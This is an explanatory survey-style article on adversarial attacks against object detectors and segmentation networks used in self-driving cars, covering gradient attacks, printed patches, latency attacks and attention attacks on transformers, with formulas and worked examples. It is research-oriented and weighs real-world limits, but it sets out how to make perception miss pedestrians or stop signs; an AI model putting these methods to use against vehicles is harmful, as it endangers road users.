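# Adversarial examples against object detection and semantic segmentation in self-driving cars

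## How a self-driving car sees, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a neural network give a wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs that look normal to a person but that the network assigns to the wrong class, often with high confidence. Self-driving cars rely on neural networks to find vehicles, people and signs in camera images, so researchers have spent about a decade testing whether such changes could make a car miss a pedestrian or brake for an obstacle that does not exist. Most of that work concerns object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel.

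### Three readings of one street scene

A camera behind the windscreen captures an image of a straight road, with a parked car on the right, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb beside the car, and a stop sign at the junction beyond.

An image classifier picks one label for the whole picture, such as "street", from a fixed list. A car can do little with that label because it doesn't show where anything is. Classifiers matter here mainly because early research on adversarial examples dealt almost entirely with them.

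An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as car 0.97, stop sign 0.91 or person 0.88. Software then discards every box that scores below a threshold, so the rest of the car's software never receives an object whose boxes all score too low. Detectors come in two main designs, and *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) attacked one of each, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. YOLO predicts boxes and classes in a single pass, which makes it fast. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain something and then classifies each region. Most YOLO versions produce several overlapping boxes for one object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes its near-duplicates.

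Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. For the scene above, the output is a map the same size as the image, with the tarmac in one colour, the pavement in another and the pedestrian as a small upright shape between them. It shows the outline of the drivable road, which a box cannot show. The map does not separate individuals, so two people standing shoulder to shoulder become one region of "person".

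### Measuring accuracy

Evaluators score both tasks with intersection over union (IoU), the area that the prediction and the true region share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector puts a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Evaluators usually accept a box of the right class if its IoU exceeds 0.5, so this one passes. Under a stricter threshold of 0.75, the same box would count as a false alarm and the pedestrian as missed.

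Average precision turns these verdicts into a score for one class. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, describe the procedure: the evaluator lowers the confidence threshold step by step and notes the precision (the share of accepted boxes that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found). The area under the resulting curve is the average precision. Here is a test set with three pedestrians and a detector that outputs four "person" boxes, one of them around a postbox:

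| Confidence of the box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | yes | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | no (postbox) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | yes | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Each correct box adds a third of the recall, so the area is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.92. If the same detector scores 0.78 for stop signs and 0.70 for cars, its mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the three scores, 0.80. An attack that erased the first box in the table would lower the pedestrian score to 0.56. A reader could not tell from that score which pedestrian the detector had missed, or how near the car was.

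Scores also depend heavily on the IoU threshold. Scores on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, are averaged over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. On that measure, *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) reported the first detector fast enough for live video to pass 60 out of 100. A benchmark table in *YOLO26* (2026) lists the largest RF-DETR model at 59.9 on the averaged measure and 78.2 at a threshold of 0.5. An attack paper that reports a fall in mAP has to state its threshold so that readers can compare the fall with another paper's.

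For segmentation, evaluators count pixels. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, define the IoU of a class as

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP is the number of pixels that the network rightly gives to the class, FP the number that it wrongly gives to it, and FN the number that belong to the class but get another label. The mean over all classes is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). Imagine a tiny image with 700 road pixels, 250 car pixels and 50 pedestrian pixels, in which the network labels half of the pedestrian as road and gets everything else right. The pedestrian class scores 25/50 = 0.50, road 700/725 = 0.97 and car 1.00, for an mIoU of 0.82. Yet 97.5% of all pixels are correct.

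Cityscapes consists of street scenes from 50 cities, with 30 labelled classes, 19 of which count in the evaluation. The best baseline in 2016 reached an mIoU of 67.1%. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large general-purpose image network, reports an mIoU of 86.7% for its own system and 87.0% for the previous best. Cordts and colleagues warned that mIoU favours objects that fill a large part of the image, because it pools the pixels of the whole test set. They proposed a second score that gives small objects more weight. A distant pedestrian contributes almost nothing to the mIoU, so a perturbation can delete one person from the map and barely change the score.

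### From perception to the brakes

Detection and segmentation belong to perception, the first stage of the driving software. A tracker links detections across frames and keeps a record of each object through short gaps in detection. A prediction module estimates where other road users will go, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The process repeats with each new camera image as the car moves. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of 53 papers on attacks and defences, described this modular chain as the industry's normal design. It said that end-to-end driving networks, which go directly from sensor data to a path or a control command, were used only for demonstrations. That description is now dated. The chipmaker Nvidia offers a design in which a classical stack and a reasoning network each generate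 a path and an arbiter chooses between them in real time, according to Nikkei Business Special's *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit 2026* (2026), a sponsored event report in Japanese. Some cars also use sensors other than cameras, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls multiple sensor types indispensable.

### How to compute an adversarial example

Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in image classifiers when they searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. The changes they found were too slight for people to notice. The same perturbation often fooled several networks, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018). *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced this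 slow search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method.

The method runs the machinery of training in the opposite direction. A network has a loss function, a number that is large when the output is far from the correct answer. Training computes how the loss responds to each weight in the network and shifts the weights to reduce it. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss responds to each pixel value and shifts the pixels to increase it:

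$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one number for each pixel value, positive if increasing that value would raise the loss and negative if decreasing it would. The sign function discards each number's size and keeps its sign, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε.

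The bound ε is the most that any pixel value may change. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a bound of 8 means that a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Every value in the image may change, but none by more than 8. Researchers use the bound as a rough measure of whether a person would notice the change. In Goodfellow and colleagues' picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon, ε is 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

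Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes to an image can fool a network because their effects add up. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have an average size of m, raising the inputs with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε increases the sum by εmn. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, each value contributes about 0.00007, and the total shift is about 10.5. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but much of their behaviour is close enough to linear for the argument to apply. On handwritten digits, one of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. That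 test used an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a visible change, but people can still read the digits easily.

One large step is crude, since the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with the step number written out, the rule is

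$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where L is the loss, α the size of a step, S the set of allowed perturbations and Π the projection, which moves any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. With a bound of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel value of 120 can climb to 128 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient at that pixel later changes sign, the value can walk back down. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of one step of size ε.

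Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were similar. They concluded that an attacker who relies only on gradients is unlikely to do much better, and the method became a standard test of robustness. Their images were handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so applying the conclusion to frames from a car's camera is an extrapolation.

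Both formulas push the output away from the correct label without targeting a particular wrong one. To target a specific label, the attacker puts that label into the loss and changes the input to reduce the loss, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The same approach can be used on any network with a loss and a gradient, including a detector or a segmentation network.

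### What the attacker can touch, know and want

A digital attack edits the numbers in the image after the camera has recorded them. To attack a car this way, someone needs access to the data inside the vehicle, and anyone with that access may have more direct ways to cause harm. A physical attack changes something in the world, such as a sign or the back of a lorry, which the camera then records at whatever distance, angle and light the car encounters it. Most of the theory was developed for digital attacks. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list 50 classical methods in a table and mark two of them as physical, though they compiled the table with digital methods in mind.

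A tight bound on every pixel makes little sense for a printed object, since the camera would lose most of so faint a pattern. Physical attacks therefore tend to use a patch: a perturbation confined to one region, with no limit on how visible it is. *DetectorGuard* (2021) gives the definition as a formula, here with simpler letters:

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, p is the pattern, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker may choose any colours inside the patch, but the rest of the image stays unchanged. This limits the area of the change rather than its strength. The patch can affect an object without covering it, whether it is close to the object or some way off.

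Attackers also differ in what they know about the target network. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the network, including its weights, which both gradient formulas require. Carmakers do not normally publish their weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and uses it against the unknown one, hoping that both have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues tested their printed patterns on three detectors they had not used to compute them, and reported success rates of up to 90% indoors and 72% outdoors. However, all of these were published research models, and a manufacturer's own network may be less similar to them than they are to one another. An attacker can also query the target repeatedly and learn from its outputs, which is practical with an online service but difficult with a car.

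A hiding attack aims to make the system miss an object that is there. In the street scene, the "person" box disappears, so the planner does not account for the pedestrian. An appearing attack aims to make the system report an object that is not there, such as a stop sign where a poster hangs. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) lists a third aim, which is to leave the box in place but change its class, so that the system reports the stop sign as some other sign. Attacks on classifiers already had this aim. Hiding is usually the most alarming of the three for a moving car, but a false obstacle can also cause a crash if the car brakes hard in front of traffic.

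### Frames and drives

Most papers report a frame-level success rate, the share of video frames in which the network's output is wrong in the way the attacker intended. The measure that matters on the road is the system-level success rate, the share of drives in which the attack changes what the vehicle does or tells its driver. The two rates can differ widely. For example, a car at 30 mph covers about 13.4 metres a second and needs roughly 15 metres to brake. If its camera takes 20 frames a second, it records about 45 frames as the car goes from 45 metres to 15 metres before a stop sign. An attack that hides the sign in 60% of those frames leaves 18 in which the detector finds it. If those 18 frames are scattered along the approach, a tracker has enough detections to follow the sign. If the hidden frames all fall in the last 18 metres before the braking point, the car might drive past the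 stop line.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured frame-level miss rates and stop-sign violation rates for five combinations of a published stop-sign attack and a detector. The highest frame-level miss rate was 71.2%, but none of the five combinations caused a stop-sign violation in simulated drives at 25, 30 and 35 mph. Part of the gap arises because the 71.2% includes misses that would have happened without the attack. It is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest, the detector, an old version of YOLO, never found the unaltered sign either. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the unaltered sign was about 66%.

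In Shen and colleagues' review, 90.5% of the works evaluated their attack or defence on a component in isolation, and only 25.4% evaluated it on the driving system. The review describes two steps that an attack has to complete. The change of pixels must become something a person can put in the street, and the network's wrong output must then make the car move wrongly. The level of automation affects the second step. A Level 2 car steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road, so a person may still catch the mistake, whereas a Level 4 robotaxi has no driver at the wheel.

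This raises the questions of whether attacks on classifiers also work on detectors and segmentation networks and, if so, whether they endanger a moving car. Judging by the formulas, the attacks should work on both, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a detector also decides whether an object exists at all, and does so again in every frame as distance and angle change. In 2017, one group concluded from experiments with printed stop signs that there was no need to worry.

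## How a perturbation makes a detector miss, invent or mislabel objects

An attack on a classifier has to change one output per image. A detector computes hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes before it reports any objects, and many of these boxes cover the same pedestrian or stop sign. The gradient formulas still apply, but the attacker needs a loss that includes all of the candidates.

### From pixels to boxes

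Faster R-CNN works in two stages. In the first, a convolutional network turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that describe the local pattern around each position. A small region proposal network then scores regions of several sizes and shapes at every position on how likely they are to contain an object of any kind. The software removes near-duplicate regions and keeps a few hundred as proposals. In the second stage, the detector takes the features inside each proposal, computes a score for every class and for "background", and adjusts the edges of the box.

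YOLO skips the proposals and divides the image into a grid. Every cell predicts the position, width and height of a box, along with a score for each class. Older versions add an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains anything. For a 640 × 640 pixel image, recent versions use three grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, which gives 8,400 candidate boxes. The 80 × 80 grid mostly handles small objects and the 20 × 20 grid large ones.

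Training usually matches several candidates to each real object, as *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) explains, so one pedestrian produces a cluster of overlapping boxes. Non-maximum suppression reduces the cluster to one box. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the procedure into four steps: delete the boxes with low confidence, sort the rest by score, calculate the IoU of each pair, and prune the duplicates. To prune, the software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring box still left.

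### Five boxes around one pedestrian

Suppose five candidate boxes cover the pedestrian at the kerb. Each pair overlaps by more than the suppression limit, and the detector discards any box that scores under 0.25. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | Original image | Attack on A alone | Attack on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
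| D | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| E | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| **Reported** | **A, 0.92** | **B, 0.71** | **nothing** |

In the original image, box A has the highest score, and suppression deletes the other four boxes. An attacker who looked only at the final output would see only A and might target that box alone. If A's score dropped to 0.08, A would no longer suppress B, and the detector would still report the pedestrian, with a confidence of 0.71. The pedestrian disappears only when all five scores are below 0.25. If the other four were below that threshold but C were at 0.26, the detector would report C.

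The duplicates that suppression normally discards therefore serve as backups, but they are not independent. The five boxes share most of their pixels, so a perturbation that lowers one box's score tends to lower its neighbours' scores too, as happens to B, C and D in the third column.

### Dense Adversary Generation

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, designed an attack around this problem and called it Dense Adversary Generation. It treats detection as a large number of classification problems, one for each proposal, and attacks them together. (The same algorithm works on segmentation networks, with pixels in place of proposals.) The loss is a sum over all N targets:

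$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n) \right]$$

X is the image, tₙ a proposal, lₙ its correct class and l′ₙ a wrong class that the attacker picks at random. The function f gives the network's raw score for a class, before conversion to a probability. The attacker changes the image to reduce L, which lowers the correct class's score and raises the wrong one's. Proposals with the same correct class in one image get the same wrong class, so the attack might try to make the network label every box on a car as "sheep".

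In each round, the algorithm runs the network and finds which proposals it still classifies correctly. It adds up the gradients for those proposals only, scales the sum so that no pixel value changes by more than half a brightness level, and adds the result to the image. A proposal that flips to a wrong class drops out of the sum, but returns if a later round flips it back. The process stops when the network gets every targeted proposal wrong, or after 150 rounds.

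An attack on a two-stage detector can also fail because the region proposal network runs on the altered image and may propose new regions that the attack did not target and that the second stage classifies correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore targeted a much denser set of proposals. While computing the attack, they raised the overlap threshold (IoU) for deleting near-duplicate proposals from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. They then kept those that overlapped a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and gave that object's class a score above 0.1. Almost any new proposal would then lie within a few pixels of one that the attack had already covered.

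Xie and colleagues attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN on 4,952 everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection. The attack reduced mAP from between 58.7% and 72.1% to below 6% for all four, while changing each pixel by an average of less than one brightness level out of 255. As a control, they shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps its strength but destroys its pattern. The most accurate network fell from 72.07% to 3.36% under the real perturbation, but only to 71.97% under the shuffled one.

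The attack did much less damage to networks it had not been computed on. Perturbations computed on one Faster R-CNN reduced the mAP of a second, with the same architecture but more training data, from 61.1% to 22.2%. The same perturbations reduced mAP only from 69.1% to 66.0% on a Faster R-CNN built on a different convolutional network, and from 78.1% to 75.9% on R-FCN, another two-stage design. Adding together perturbations from two different networks lowered R-FCN's mAP further, to 67.3%. An attacker who doesn't know what network a car runs should expect drops closer to those on the last two networks than to the much larger one in the white-box test.

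### A loss for each goal

Dense Adversary Generation mostly mislabels. For a hiding attack, the wrong class doesn't matter, and the loss only has to measure how far the candidates are above the threshold. A simple version is

$$L_{\text{hide}} = \sum_{i \in B} \max(0,\; s_i - \tau)$$

where B is the set of candidates that overlap the object, sᵢ their scores and τ the threshold. In the example with the pedestrian, the loss is 2.15 for the original image, 1.24 after the attack on A alone and 0 when all five boxes have gone. A box already below the threshold contributes nothing, so the gradient concentrates on the survivors. In practice an attacker would aim somewhat below τ to leave a margin.

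An appearing attack reverses the sign. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, use a loss of this kind, here without a second term that spreads the false boxes across the image:

$$L_{\text{appear}} = \sum_{i \in R} \max(0,\; (\tau + \gamma) - s_i)$$

With their threshold of 0.25 and a margin γ of 0.3, the loss pushes the score of each candidate in the region R up to 0.55. They apply it to the whole scene. To invent one stop sign at a particular spot, an attacker would limit R to the candidates there and use their stop-sign scores. Inventing an object should be easier than hiding one, at least within a single frame, because only one candidate has to score above the threshold.

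To make a detector mislabel a stop sign, the attacker can apply the loss of Xie and colleagues only to the candidates on that sign and choose a wrong class, such as "speed limit". It matters that the loss lowers the stop-sign score as well as raising the speed-limit score, because many detectors run non-maximum suppression separately for each class. If a stop-sign box stays above the threshold, it survives next to the new speed-limit box, and the driving software receives both.

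An attack can also move an object's box to the wrong place. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu, 2024) adds two terms to the loss, one for the error in the coordinates and one for the overlap with the true box. On everyday photographs, this attack matched or beat projected gradient descent on the class scores for most of the networks tested. On street scenes it was weaker, but its perturbations were also less visible.

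### Attacks on processing time

Non-maximum suppression also takes longer when there are more boxes, because comparing n candidates pairwise takes up to n(n − 1)/2 calculations. An attacker could exploit this to delay detection, and a car that receives correct boxes too late may brake too late. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) computed a single perturbation that fills each of many different frames with phantom boxes. It leaves the real detections in place, so the attack may go unnoticed for longer. Earlier research had mostly ignored the time suppression takes because, as *Overload* points out, it is negligible on the powerful graphics processors that researchers use. The small computers in vehicles and other devices have less computing power, and Chen and colleagues reported that their own attack made image processing up to ten times slower.

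It is hard to flood a detector with candidates while keeping its real detections. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for an attack called Groundswell on a small YOLOv5 network. The attack's most aggressive setting raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000, and so the number of possible pairs from about 5,000 to 180 million. Total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, and the detector lost 82% of its original detections. A gentler setting kept 64% of the original detections, but processing took 24.0 milliseconds, within the 30-millisecond budget adopted for a self-driving car in the Groundswell paper.

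Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested four of these attacks on 15 YOLO models in *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025) and concluded that they are "just fantasy" in their current form. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version. They also measured how long suppression takes for a given number of boxes on seven hardware platforms. When suppression ran on a GPU, no attack could produce enough boxes to exceed a budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On a CPU, suppression could take two seconds when YOLOv5 was attacked, but it stayed under 500 milliseconds for YOLOv8, which passes it at most about 8,000 boxes.

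Whether Groundswell's 41.4 milliseconds counts as a failure depends partly on the deadline. It is harmless if the budget is 100 milliseconds but too long if the budget is 30. In their survey, Gu, Gao and colleagues also object to one proposed remedy, lowering the cap on the number of boxes that suppression returns. The cap applies after suppression has finished, so it protects the tracker from the flood of boxes but doesn't make suppression faster.

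Some recent detectors, including YOLOv10 and YOLO26, skip non-maximum suppression because they are trained to give each object a single high-scoring box. In the *TrackFlood* experiments, these detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal under attack. The phantom boxes still reached the tracker, which compares every new detection with every object it is following. With perturbations limited to 8 brightness levels and ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, the combined running time of detector and tracker rose by between 9% and 47%, and no frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. At 32 levels, the worst combination of detector and tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

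Two other attacks on trackers had far more serious effects in simulation. Gu, Gao and colleagues report that SlowTrack, a digital attack, caused a crash in about 95% of simulated drives with the Apollo driving software, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. SlowPerception, which projects its pattern into the scene, led to collisions in 97%. Both rates come from the researchers who developed the attacks and chose the test set-ups. A separate measurement of SlowTrack on a vehicle-class computer found that the tracker's list grew from about 20 objects to nearly 1,700, and its running time from 3 to 140 milliseconds. The attack also almost completely destroyed tracking accuracy, so an attacker would hardly need the delay.

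### How newer detectors hold up

Many of the most accurate detectors are now transformers. A detection transformer, or DETR, starts with a feature map, as Faster R-CNN does. An encoder then applies attention, which updates each position in the map with an average of the features at other positions, using weights computed for that position. A decoder with a fixed number of slots, 300 in the fast version RT-DETR, processes the result, and each slot outputs one box with a class or "no object". Training assigns each real object to exactly one slot, so DETR needs no non-maximum suppression.

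In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attack the attention weights directly, using projected gradient descent to push the raw weights at every position inside a detected box towards a harmful target. The simplest target makes all the weights equal, so that each of these positions takes in the same average of the whole image. The loss uses neither class scores nor boxes. They compared their attack with the previous best, from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025), giving both a bound of 8 brightness levels and ten steps. The table shows the mAP on COCO. Its DINO detectors are a refinement of DETR and are unrelated to the DINOv3 network mentioned earlier.

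| Detector | Original | Yahn and colleagues | Jayasundara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 4.18 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 4.73 |
| DINO, EVA (over a billion parameters) | 62.1 | 12.2 | 11.56 |

The first of these detectors scored 39.9 under random noise of the same strength. With a different target for the attention weights, the Swin-L version fell further, to 1.44. The largest network kept the most accuracy but still lost 81%. Patches can be just as destructive. In *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, Alam and colleagues (2025) reduced average precision to zero with a pair of patches, one of which steers the detector's attention to the other. An mAP close to zero could mean that objects vanished, changed class or were lost among false boxes, and a car would respond differently to each.

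White-box results on street scenes are similar. Nazeri and colleagues retrained four DETR networks on KITTI, a set of images recorded from a car. One step of the fast gradient sign method lowered the smallest network's average precision from 37.8 to 32.4. Ten steps of projected gradient descent, limited to changes of about 10 brightness levels, lowered it to 4.4.

Transfer attacks on the newer detectors have much less uniform results. Jayasundara and colleagues list five attacks, computed on substitute networks with twice the usual bound, that lowered the score of DINO with Swin-L from 56.8 to between 42.3 and 50.7. Attacks transfer far better between closely related transformers. A perturbation computed on DETR lowered DINO's score from 49.2 to 12.2 when both used ResNet-50 to make the feature map.

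In Nazeri and colleagues' street-scene tests, a projected gradient descent attack on the smallest DETR also lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy by about 26 points from 55.3, or nearly half. This drop was 77.6% as large as DETR's own. Nazeri and colleagues describe the transfer from DETR to Faster R-CNN as limited, which understates these results. Both networks used ResNet-50 and were trained on the same images, which probably helped the attack transfer.

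Reports conflict on how well patches transfer between networks. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time against the much older YOLOv2, but patches from YOLO networks succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN. Direction also mattered, with patches from a transformer fooling YOLO networks about 74% of the time and patches from YOLO networks fooling the transformer 16% to 62% of the time. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions, and better results on a pedestrian dataset with plain backgrounds than on COCO. Transfer success evidently depends on the patch and the test images as well as on the two networks.

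Patches made for another task have little effect on detectors. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) applied patches designed for image classifiers to four recent YOLO versions. YOLOv11 fell from 45.7 to 41.5 mAP, and the other three lost between 3 and 4.4 points. Combining the patch with ordinary image noise lowered YOLOv11 to 25.5 mAP, but noise reduces accuracy by itself, so the patch accounts for only part of that drop.

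### What digital attacks assume about the camera feed

The strongest of these results require the attacker to know the network's weights and to alter each frame between the camera and the detector. Computing a new perturbation for each frame also takes time. The per-frame version of TrackFlood uses 40 gradient steps on a YOLO network, which would have to fit into the 33 milliseconds between frames from a camera recording 30 frames a second. The unattacked detector in the Groundswell tests needed about 15 milliseconds for a single pass. An attacker who can alter the frames could also freeze the picture or replay an old one without knowing anything about the network.

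An attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance and add it unchanged to every frame, which avoids having to compute a new one for each frame in real time. It is generally weaker, and the attacker still needs access to the camera feed. Some vehicles may also be open to attack through the sensor data they exchange by radio. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CP-FREEZER*, sent manipulated messages to a test vehicle that combined its own laser scans with those of others, and slowed its processing by a factor of more than 90, to over three seconds a frame. A car that relies on its own cameras would not be exposed to this attack, because it targets shared laser data.

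An attacker without access to the image data has to change what the camera captures. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* that digital attacks are computed and tested under the same unchanging conditions, and that an attacker cannot alter the sky. A perturbation spread over the whole image therefore has no direct physical counterpart. Groundswell proposes a sticker on the camera lens or a projection onto a surface ahead of the car, but all of its tests were digital.

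## How a perturbation corrupts a segmentation map

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, and an attack succeeds by changing those classes. Unlike a detector, the network has no confidence threshold for an object to fall below and no duplicate boxes to suppress. An attacker who can only place an object in the street also needs it to change the labels of pixels outside the object. Making the network label a billboard as vegetation gains the attacker little, but a billboard that made it label the pedestrian beside it as road would be dangerous. Whether that can happen depends on how much of the image the network uses to label each pixel.

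### Where a pixel's label comes from

A single grey pixel could belong to a road, a pavement, a wall or a van, so the network computes each pixel's label from a wide area around it, called the receptive field. FCN-8s, an early design that several of the first attack studies used, starts with an encoder that halves the image's resolution five times. Each position on the coarse grid then corresponds to 32 × 32 pixels, so a filter of 3 × 3 positions spans at least 96 × 96 pixels. A decoder enlarges the result to the original size and adds features from earlier layers to sharpen the outlines.

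Later designs draw on more of the image. PSPNet supplements the features at every position with averages over large regions, up to the entire image. Networks fast enough for live video usually have two or more parallel branches to extract context and fine detail separately, as Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*.

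An attacker can exploit this use of context. If a billboard lies within the receptive field of a pedestrian's pixels, the loss at those pixels has a gradient with respect to the billboard's colours, which the attacker can use to adjust them. Rossolini and colleagues cite an experiment by Nakka and Salzmann in which changes to one area of a street image altered the labels of chosen objects elsewhere.

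Overlapping receptive fields also make the attack harder. Neighbouring output pixels share most of their receptive fields, so an attacker cannot choose a separate perturbation for each, and a change that flips one pixel may push another back to its correct label. For this reason, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* that it was not clear in advance whether one perturbation could control the map for many different images.

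### A loss shared by every pixel

Training and attack usually use the same loss, the average cross-entropy over all N pixels:

$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i, \qquad L_i = -\ln p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class of pixel i. A pixel with pᵢ = 0.90 has a loss of 0.11, and one with pᵢ = 0.05 has a loss of 3.00.

Raising the loss brings a classifier closer to a wrong answer, but an attack on a segmentation network can keep raising the loss without changing any more labels. Once a road pixel has been labelled "car", lowering its road probability from 5% to 1% adds 1.6 to the loss without changing the map. Such pixels also influence the perturbation most, so much of the attack's effort goes to labels it has already changed. The derivative of a pixel's loss, −ln p, with respect to the network's raw score for the correct class has size 1 − p, where p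 is the predicted probability of that class. This is 0.95 for a mislabelled pixel with p = 0.05, but only 0.10 for a correctly labelled pixel with p = 0.90.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, changed projected gradient descent to correct this. Their version splits the loss into two groups and weights them differently:

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{N} \sum_{i \in \text{correct}} L_i + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i \in \text{wrong}} L_i, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

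The algorithm re-sorts the pixels into the two groups at every step. T is the total number of steps and t the current one, so λ starts at 0 and rises towards one half. The first step counts only the pixels that the network still labels correctly, and the last few count both groups almost equally. Keeping λ at 0 worked less well, because mislabelled pixels then get no weight and can return to their correct labels. Gu, Zhao and colleagues treat Dense Adversary Generation, the attack described earlier for detectors, as the special case in which λ stays at 0.

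### Eight pixels under attack

Suppose a map has two rows of four pixels, and a pedestrian fills the third column. The table shows invented probabilities for each pixel's correct class after four of 20 attack steps.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | road, now "car", 0.05 | road, now "car", 0.10 | person, 0.60 | road, 0.70 |
| **Bottom row** | road, now "car", 0.10 | road, 0.80 | person, 0.55 | road, 0.75 |

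The three wrong pixels have a combined loss of 7.6 and the five correct ones a combined loss of 2.0, so fewer than half of the pixels account for 79% of the total. Suppose that raising one colour value in the image by one brightness level would add 0.030 to the loss of the wrong pixels and subtract 0.021 from the loss of the correct ones. Ordinary projected gradient descent adds these changes to get +0.009, so it raises the value. This makes the correctly classified pedestrian and road pixels slightly harder to misclassify.

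At the fifth step of SegPGD, λ is 4/40, or 0.1. The weighted sum is 0.9 × (−0.021) + 0.1 × 0.030 = −0.016, so the algorithm lowers the value instead, which pushes the five correct pixels towards wrong labels. If the numbers stayed the same until the twentieth step, where λ is 0.475, the sum would be +0.003, and the algorithm would raise the value to keep the already flipped pixels misclassified.

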